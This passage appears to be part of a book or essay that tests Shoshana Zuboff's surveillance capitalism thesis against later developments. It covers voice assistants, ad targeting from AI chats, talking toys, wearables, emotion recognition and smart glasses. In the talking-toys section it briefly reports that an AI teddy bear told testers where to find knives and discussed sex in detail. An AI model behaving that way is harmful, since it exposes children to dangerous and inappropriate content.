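Facebook closed M, the assistant in its Messenger app, in January 2018. Microsoft withdrew the phone apps for its assistant, Cortana, in 2021 and the Windows app in 2023. The technology site The Information reported in 2018 that only about 2 percent of people with Alexa devices had bought anything by voice that year, a figure Amazon disputed. According to The Wall Street Journal, Amazon's devices business lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021. (Popular Science's *Alexa is about to send everything you tell it to Amazon* gives the first year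 as 2007, apparently a slip.)

People mostly used their speakers to play music, set timers and check the weather, which earns Amazon little. It is also hard to choose products such as shoes from a spoken description. Zuboff may have been right that speech removes some of the effort of comparing products, but people often want to compare them before they buy.

Voice assistants help test Zuboff's disagreement with Morozov over whether companies will keep collecting data that doesn't make money. Microsoft and Facebook gave up on their assistants, as Morozov would expect. Amazon kept going through years of losses, which seems to support Zuboff, though it may have hoped to outlast its rivals, as Morozov thinks Uber did. Amazon's willingness to take losses also had limits, since the layoffs it began in late 2022 hit the devices division hard.

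### Alexa+ and the return of the forecast

Generative assistants, which run on large language models, could still make the forecast come true. In February 2025 Amazon announced one called Alexa+, at $19.99 a month or free with a Prime subscription. The following month it told some customers that they could no longer keep their recordings off its servers. Amazon had introduced that option in 2021, according to SlashGear's *Amazon's New Policy Change Might Make You Throw Out Your Alexa Device*. With it on, the Echo converted speech to text itself and sent Amazon only the transcript, so Amazon still received people's requests without hearing how they spoke.

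Amazon ended the option to stop Alexa from sending it voice recordings on March 28, 2025. BGR's *You Can No Longer Stop Alexa From Sending Voice Recordings To Amazon* quotes the company's explanation that its generative features "rely on the processing power of Amazon's secure cloud". The Washington Times (2025) reports that Amazon moved the affected customers to a setting that deletes recordings after processing. According to KIRO 7, the company said that fewer than 0.03 percent of Echo users had chosen the old option. This figure is weak evidence that customers did not care, because only three Echo models offered the option and many owners had probably never heard of it.

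Amazon has since built Alexa+ into the tablets it launched in October 2026 (Keith, 2026, *Introducing all-new Amazon Alexa Tablets*). In Japan, where Alexa+ arrived the next month, it connects to a restaurant guide, two food delivery services and a ticket seller (小島, 2026, *Amazonが生成AI搭載の「Alexa+」を日本で提供開始、月額3000円でプライム会員は追加料金なし*), which is close to the marketplace Zuboff imagined.

Amazon also has much more reason than it once did to sell influence over Alexa's answers. Its advertising revenue grew from $2.95 billion in 2016 to $78 billion a year, according to *Amazon's $78bn ad machine now sets the defaults agencies buy inside* (Rijo, 2026). In July 2025 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that advertising could have a role in conversations with Alexa+. Some American customers can now text Alexa to buy or reorder products and track prices, but Amazon has not said whether the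 replies will include advertisements, according to *Amazon's Alexa for Shopping takes orders by text, invite-only for now* (Rijo, 2026).

A voice assistant's first suggestion already influences what people choose. On Fire TV, Amazon's television system, people pick Alexa's top result 40 percent more often with Alexa+ (Rijo, 2026, *Fire TV users pick Alexa's top result 40% more often with Alexa+*). Better suggestions would explain the increase without any manipulation. But the more often people accept the first answer, the more a film studio or dog food manufacturer would pay to be that answer. Zuboff calls this opportunity to shape behavior economies of action.

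### Advertising in Meta AI and ChatGPT

Since December 16, 2025, Meta, Facebook's parent company, has used people's typed and spoken conversations with its AI assistant to choose the advertisements and posts they see, though not initially in the European Union, Britain or South Korea. Someone who chats about hiking may see advertisements for boots. Meta says it does not target advertisements using conversations about topics such as religion, health and politics. When Meta announced the policy, users could opt out only by not using the assistant. Meta now has a version of what the Facebook executive responsible for M, an earlier assistant that failed, described to reporters in 2015. Zuboff quotes him as saying, "We start capturing all of your intent from the things you want to ...".

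OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, for adults in the United States who use the free version or the cheapest paid plan. It matches the ads to the topic of the conversation and, unless users turn personalization off, to their earlier chats. The company says advertisers cannot see conversations or influence the answers.

Both companies use what people say to predict which advertisement will work, as Zuboff expected of voice assistants. She put too much weight on speech, since people type much of this conversation. No company has become the One Voice either. Amazon's new tablets include Google's app store, where owners can get rival assistants.

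### Talking toys

Zuboff worried that children would grow up with the One Voice and see no boundary between themselves and the market. Her example is My Friend Cayla, a doll that answered questions through a phone app. The app recorded what the child said and sent it to Nuance, a speech recognition company, which turned it into text. The app then searched Google and other websites for an answer. The terms of service allowed the companies to use the recordings "for other services and products". Zuboff treats this permission as evidence that the companies sold the recordings.

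In 2017 Germany's Federal Network Agency banned the doll as an illegal surveillance device and urged parents to destroy it. The agency objected that the doll looked innocent but hid a microphone that strangers nearby could connect to over Bluetooth. It did not have to prove that anyone used the recordings for advertising.

Today's AI toys collect more, because a language model can keep a child talking about anything and some toys remember earlier conversations. In January 2026 security researchers found that anyone with a Google account could read about 50,000 conversations between children and toys made by Bondu, and the company quickly fixed the flaw. The toys' answers are a newer danger. Cayla mostly looked up its answers, so its critics concentrated on what it recorded. In November 2025 the American consumer group PIRG reported that Kumma, a teddy bear that used an OpenAI model, told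 testers where to find knives and discussed sex in detail.

### Is AI surveillance capitalism?

Zuboff told El País in December 2025 that AI is "simply surveillance capitalism continuing to evolve and expand". Meta's assistant fits that description well, but other assistants fit it less well by her own definitions.

A company funded by subscriptions can make money from an assistant without forecasting what its customers will buy. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it would keep its assistant, Claude, free of advertising. But a subscription doesn't guarantee that a company won't make such forecasts, since Amazon charges for Alexa+ and also runs one of the world's largest advertising businesses. The clearest exception is a model that people download and run on their own computers, because it can answer questions without sending their words to anyone.

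Training AI models on conversations only partly fits Zuboff's definition of surveillance capitalism. OpenAI uses conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts to improve its models unless people switch this off. This matches the first half of her definition, because the company takes human experience as raw material, usually without paying for it. But the product is a more capable model, and OpenAI does not have to predict or change the behavior of the person who supplied the conversation. AI companies often obtain their material in the way Zuboff describes, though only some of them make money by predicting or changing people's behavior.

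Zuboff's older argument about inequality may explain more. Varian, the Google economist, predicted that everyone would want a digital assistant because rich people already had human ones. She replied that control over one's own data would become a privilege of the wealthy. ChatGPT's prices partly support her argument, because people on the more expensive plans see no advertisements. But even those who pay $20 a month for a personal account have to change a setting to stop OpenAI from training on their conversations, while business customers are exempt by default.

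## What can be read from bodies and faces?

A voice assistant can only record people when they speak, but a sensor can measure a body that is silent, asleep or walking to the shops. In chapter 8, Zuboff calls this body rendition and writes that companies treat the body as "a behaving object to be tracked and calculated for indexing and search". Chapter 9 discusses software that infers feelings from faces, though it is much less clear what the sensors are measuring there.

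Phones already reveal where the body is. In *Your Location has been Shared 5,398 Times!* (2015), Almuhimedi, Schaub and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University told 23 Android users how often their apps had accessed personal data. One learned that apps had accessed their location 5,398 times in 14 days. Zuboff adds that this was done for advertisers, insurers and other buyers, but the researchers counted only how often apps accessed the location and did not trace where the data went.

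### From the wrist to the server

A fitness tracker measures only a few things directly. An accelerometer registers movement. A green light shines into the skin, and a sensor measures how much is reflected, which changes with each pulse of blood. Some models add an air pressure sensor to count floors climbed. Software infers the rest. It counts a regular swing of the arm as steps, and a long spell of stillness with a slow pulse as sleep. It may miss steps when someone is pushing a pram, because the arm hardly moves.

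The tracker usually sends its readings over Bluetooth to an app on the phone, which forwards them to the manufacturer's servers. Zuboff's main evidence about what happens to the data on the way is *Every Step You Fake* (Hilts, Parsons and Knockel, 2016), a study of nine trackers by Open Effect, a Canadian nonprofit, and the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto. The study compared the data the devices transmitted with what the companies' policies disclosed and what the companies handed over when customers asked for their records.

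According to a summary, Citizen Lab's *Every Step You Fake* (2016) found that every tracker tested except the Apple Watch had a Bluetooth address that outsiders could use to follow it. (Zuboff describes this as the phone's address, but the study tested the trackers'.) Apps from Garmin, Withings and Bellabeat sent some data without proper protection, and Jawbone's app routinely sent out the user's exact location for no obvious reason. Companies also gave themselves broad rights to use fitness data and in some cases to sell it. People could also fabricate fitness records, which is the weakness the title refers to. This mattered because lawyers had begun to use such records in court and insurers were taking an interest in them.

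Jawbone has since gone out of business, and the industry's privacy policies have become easier to compare. In *Privacy in consumer wearable technologies*, Doherty, Baldwin and colleagues (2025) scored the policies of 17 manufacturers against 24 criteria, on a scale from 24 (lowest risk) to 72. Google scored best with 33 and Xiaomi worst with 60. About three-quarters of the companies did badly on reporting when they give data to governments and other parties, while 65 percent did well on letting users switch off targeted advertising.

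These scores are a weak guide to how companies behave, as Doherty and colleagues acknowledge. In 2022 Google, which scored best, agreed to pay $391.5 million after 40 US states accused it of tracking people who had turned off their location history. Zuboff cites an older study of diabetes apps, which similarly found that apps with a privacy policy were about as likely to share sensitive information with third parties as apps without one (79 percent versus 76 percent).

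### What a heart monitor is worth

Zuboff contrasts this traffic with a 2002 review of "wireless telemedicine", which proposed monitoring elderly people at home. Its diagram shows only the patient, the hospital's servers and the physician. As in the Aware Home, the data was meant to serve the person it described. The chain of recipients is now much longer, and *What Clinicians Should Tell Patients About Wearable Devices and Data Privacy* advises doctors to warn patients that manufacturers are very likely to share or sell their data.

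Patients may still want the device. The Apple Heart Study, which researchers at Stanford published in 2019, enrolled 419,297 people whose watches checked for signs of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. The watch alerted 0.5 percent of them, and the researchers mailed many of these people a patch that records the heart's electrical activity. When the watch flagged an irregular pulse in someone wearing the patch, the patch confirmed atrial fibrillation 84 percent of the time.

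That study had no comparison group, but a Dutch trial published in 2026 had one. It followed 437 people aged 65 or over with a raised risk of stroke. Over six months, doctors diagnosed atrial fibrillation in 9.6 percent of those who received a watch and 2.3 percent of those who received ordinary care. The trial was too small to show whether earlier diagnosis prevented strokes.

None of this required selling anyone's pulse data to an advertiser, which supports Zuboff's distinction between rendition and surveillance capitalism. But the three-party diagram would also exclude some useful work. Doherty and colleagues point to research that monitors influenza outbreaks by pooling data from many wearers, which would be impossible if each record stayed between one patient and one doctor.

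American law does little to limit who can get these readings. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, applies to healthcare providers and health insurers, but *The Role of Wearables in Heart Failure* notes that it does not cover technology manufacturers. Federal law therefore lets a tracker company use, share or sell readings as long as it does not deceive its customers, although an FTC rule requires the company to notify them if it discloses health data without their authorization. Some states are stricter. Since 2024, Washington has required a company to get a customer's signed authorization before selling their health data.

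In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally requires explicit consent for using health data. Hilts and colleagues report that in 2015 the EU's data protection supervisor advised companies to treat fitness data as sensitive when it can be used to infer something about a person's health. In 2023 the privacy group NOYB challenged how Google-owned Fitbit handled consent, complaining that it made users agree to send their data abroad and let them withdraw consent only by deleting their accounts.

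A restriction on use may protect people better. To get the European Commission's approval to buy Fitbit, Google promised not to use health data from its wristbands and watches for advertising in Europe for ten years. Google still completed the purchase in 2021, so it must have wanted Fitbit for something other than better advertising forecasts in Europe.

### How software infers a feeling

Companies can buy emotion analysis to learn how people feel. For example, a webcam might film a woman, with her consent, as she watches a car manufacturer's new advertisement. Software then finds her face in each frame and tracks points such as the corners of her mouth and the inner ends of her eyebrows.

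The developers have already paid people to look at many other faces and label each with an expression or emotion. From these examples, a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, has learned which facial patterns tend to go with which labels. It scores each frame of the woman's face for joy, disgust and so on, and the manufacturer receives a graph on which the joy score rises when a dog jumps into the car. The scores estimate how the labelers would have described her face. Concluding that she felt joy requires a further inference, which adding more labeled faces does not test.

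Zuboff's example is Realeyes, a company that sold this kind of analysis to marketers and reported having 5.5 million labeled frames of more than 7,000 people. In 2015 the European Commission put 3.6 million euros into SEWA, a project to read people's emotions as they watched videos and relate those emotions to how much they liked the videos. Zuboff writes that Realeyes won the grant, but it was one of several partners in a consortium led by Imperial College London.

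Many such systems build on the work of the psychologist Paul Ekman. In 1978 he and Wallace Friesen published a catalog of the face's elementary movements, and he later argued that six basic emotions underlie the wider range of expressions. Rosalind Picard, a professor at the MIT Media Lab, proposed that computers could automate the analysis. In her 1997 book *Affective Computing*, she imagined software that would coach a student for a job interview or help autistic children with emotional skills. She also worried about "an army of sales people" exploiting customers' moods, but thought engineers could develop safeguards.

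Picard and Rana el Kaliouby, a researcher in her group, founded Affectiva to develop the technology. They had wanted to focus on medical uses, but the Media Lab's corporate sponsors kept asking whether it could measure customers' reactions. Picard told a journalist that the chief executive was "absolutely not comfortable with the medical space", and the company pushed Picard out three years after its founding. By 2016 Kaliouby was running Affectiva, which had 4.8 million videos of faces and 1,400 brands as clients.

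Zuboff attributes the company's change of direction to the prediction imperative. Morozov's explanation fits equally well, because advertisers were offering money and a young company needed it. Later events favor Morozov. Zuboff cites a forecast that the market for emotion analysis and related hardware would reach $54 billion in 2021. That year Smart Eye, a Swedish company that monitors drivers for drowsiness and distraction, bought Affectiva for about $73.5 million. In 2023 Amazon abandoned Halo, a wristband that tracked sleep and also rated the wearer's tone of voice. Picard later co-founded Empatica, whose wristband alerts caregivers to possible epileptic seizures, a use much closer to her original aim.

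### Does a scowl mean anger?

Zuboff writes as if emotion-recognition software works. In her account, machines capture a split second of disgust on the face of a viewer who can say only that she liked the film. Zuboff explicitly sidesteps the question of what an emotion is, so she relies on the companies' descriptions of their own products.

A few months after Zuboff's book came out, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues published a review of more than a thousand studies. A scowl can reveal anger only if people usually scowl when they are angry, seldom scowl otherwise, and this holds across different cultures and situations. The review found that facial movements do not meet these conditions well enough for anyone to infer an emotion from them with confidence. According to Barrett, less than 30 percent of angry people scowl. People also scowl when they are concentrating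 or have heard a bad joke.

Other researchers see more order in faces. Alan Cowen and colleagues used software to analyze six million videos from 144 countries and found that 16 kinds of expression tended to occur in similar settings around the world, such as weddings or fireworks displays. This is good evidence that expressions are not arbitrary. But a pattern across millions of videos is weak evidence of what any one person feels, and the researchers did not ask the people in the videos what they felt.

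Advertisers may find facial expressions useful without knowing what viewers feel. In a 2015 paper, Daniel McDuff and colleagues, several of them from Affectiva, used more than 12,000 webcam recordings to predict which of 170 advertisements viewers would like. Given one advertisement that viewers liked and one that they did not, the model would rank them correctly about 85 percent of the time. A smile can help forecast an advertisement's success even if "joy" is the wrong name for what the viewer felt. The scientific objection therefore weakens Zuboff's theory less than it weakens her description of the technology, although ranking advertisements with volunteers is far from reaching a customer at a vulnerable moment.

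General-purpose AI models can now label facial expressions too. In 2025 Benjamin Nelson and colleagues tested three of them on photographs of actors posing expressions. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave the intended label for 86 percent of the pictures, about as good as people, and all three models tended to mistake fear for surprise. Scores were much lower on MME-Emotion, a 2025 test with more than 6,000 video clips, where the best of 20 models scored 39 percent for recognizing emotions.

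Newer models have replaced those and may do much better. But an actor posing fear is not afraid, so even a perfect score on the photographs would show only that a model recognizes the pose. A larger change is that the newer models can combine a face with words and surroundings, which people also use to judge how somebody feels. A chatbot doesn't need to analyze the face of someone who tells it she is furious, and Meta already uses conversations with its assistant to choose advertisements.

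### Right and wrong readings

An accurate reading can expose something a person meant to keep private. A shop that knows a customer is miserable can offer her a treat when she is least likely to refuse. This harm concerns Zuboff most, and it gets worse as the software becomes more accurate.

An inaccurate reading can hurt someone who had nothing to hide. In 2018 Lauren Rhue ran photographs of 400 professional basketball players through two commercial emotion-recognition programs. One of them, Face++, rated Black players as angrier than white players even when they were smiling equally. If an employer used such scores, a calm applicant could lose a job because a program rated their face as angry, and would probably never find out why. Zuboff quotes researchers who predicted personality from Facebook likes and warned that such predictions could be dangerous "even if incorrect", but she does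 not develop the point.

The EU's AI Act addresses both concerns by banning AI systems that infer people's emotions at work and in education. The ban took effect in February 2025, and violations carry fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The law's preamble cites the "limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability" of such systems, almost exactly the failings Barrett and her colleagues identified. It also cites the imbalance of power, since an employee or pupil can hardly refuse.

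The ban has exceptions for medical and safety reasons, but according to the European Commission's guidelines, these do not let an employer monitor staff for burnout. Detecting a pilot's tiredness is allowed because fatigue legally counts as a physical state, not an emotion. The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices, so it does not prohibit using software to check the wording of an email for anger. A call center may analyze customers' voices for impatience, but not those of its employees.

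Market research, the use Zuboff describes at greatest length, therefore remains legal. Since August 2026, companies that use emotion recognition have had to tell the people exposed to it, with an exception for some law enforcement. The Act also classes permitted emotion recognition as high-risk and sets requirements for testing and human oversight. These requirements were due to apply the same month, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027.

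### Glasses, pendants and other people

It is easier to notify customers or employees than everyone who walks past a camera. Zuboff reports that in 2015 technology companies and consumer advocates met under the US Department of Commerce to draft voluntary guidelines on facial recognition. The companies insisted that they should be free to identify a "stranger on the street" without asking first, and the advocates walked out.

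Zuboff described Facebook as the fiercest opponent of laws requiring consent and expected it to accept nothing less than "total conquest". But in 2021 Facebook announced that it would shut down the facial recognition system on its social network and delete more than a billion people's face templates. It had recently agreed to pay $650 million to settle a lawsuit under an Illinois law that lets people sue companies for collecting biometric data without written consent. Zuboff had written that if rendition is interrupted, "surveillance capitalism cannot stand". However, the company, now called Meta, increased its annual revenue from $118 billion in 2021 to $201 billion in 2025, so it evidently did not depend on this one kind of data.

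Meta's smart glasses have revived the issue. They contain a camera, microphones and a generative assistant that can answer questions about what the wearer is looking at. Meta's partner EssilorLuxottica sold more than seven million pairs of smart glasses in 2025. In 2024 two Harvard students linked a pair to a face search engine and a language model, and could find the names and home addresses of strangers they met. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta was planning its own feature, known internally as Name Tag, to identify people through the glasses.

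Even without facial recognition, the recordings can be seen by people far from the wearer. In early 2026 two Swedish newspapers, Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten, reported that contractors in Kenya who labeled footage from Meta's glasses had seen people undressing and using the toilet. The Roomba testers had at least signed an agreement, which a wearer's partner who walks into the bedroom has not done.

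Recording pendants and wristbands do the same with speech. Some listen all day and use a language model to produce summaries, reminders or remarks like those of a companion. Amazon agreed to buy one manufacturer, Bee, in July 2025, and Meta bought another, Limitless, that December. Bee said that it deleted the audio after transcribing it, but a transcript still preserves what the wearer's friends said over dinner. These devices are designed to record the "casual talk" that Zuboff thought smart speakers were collecting.

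Zuboff's account of consent focuses on buyers, who can in principle read the terms or return the product. Bystanders have neither option, and the law mostly relies on the wearer to protect them. About a dozen US states require everyone in a private conversation to agree before someone records it, so if a wearer forgets to ask, the wearer may be breaking the law rather than the company that sold the recording pendant. With Meta's glasses, bystanders depend on noticing a small light that comes on when the camera is recording. In October 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that a hobbyist was disabling the light for about $60.
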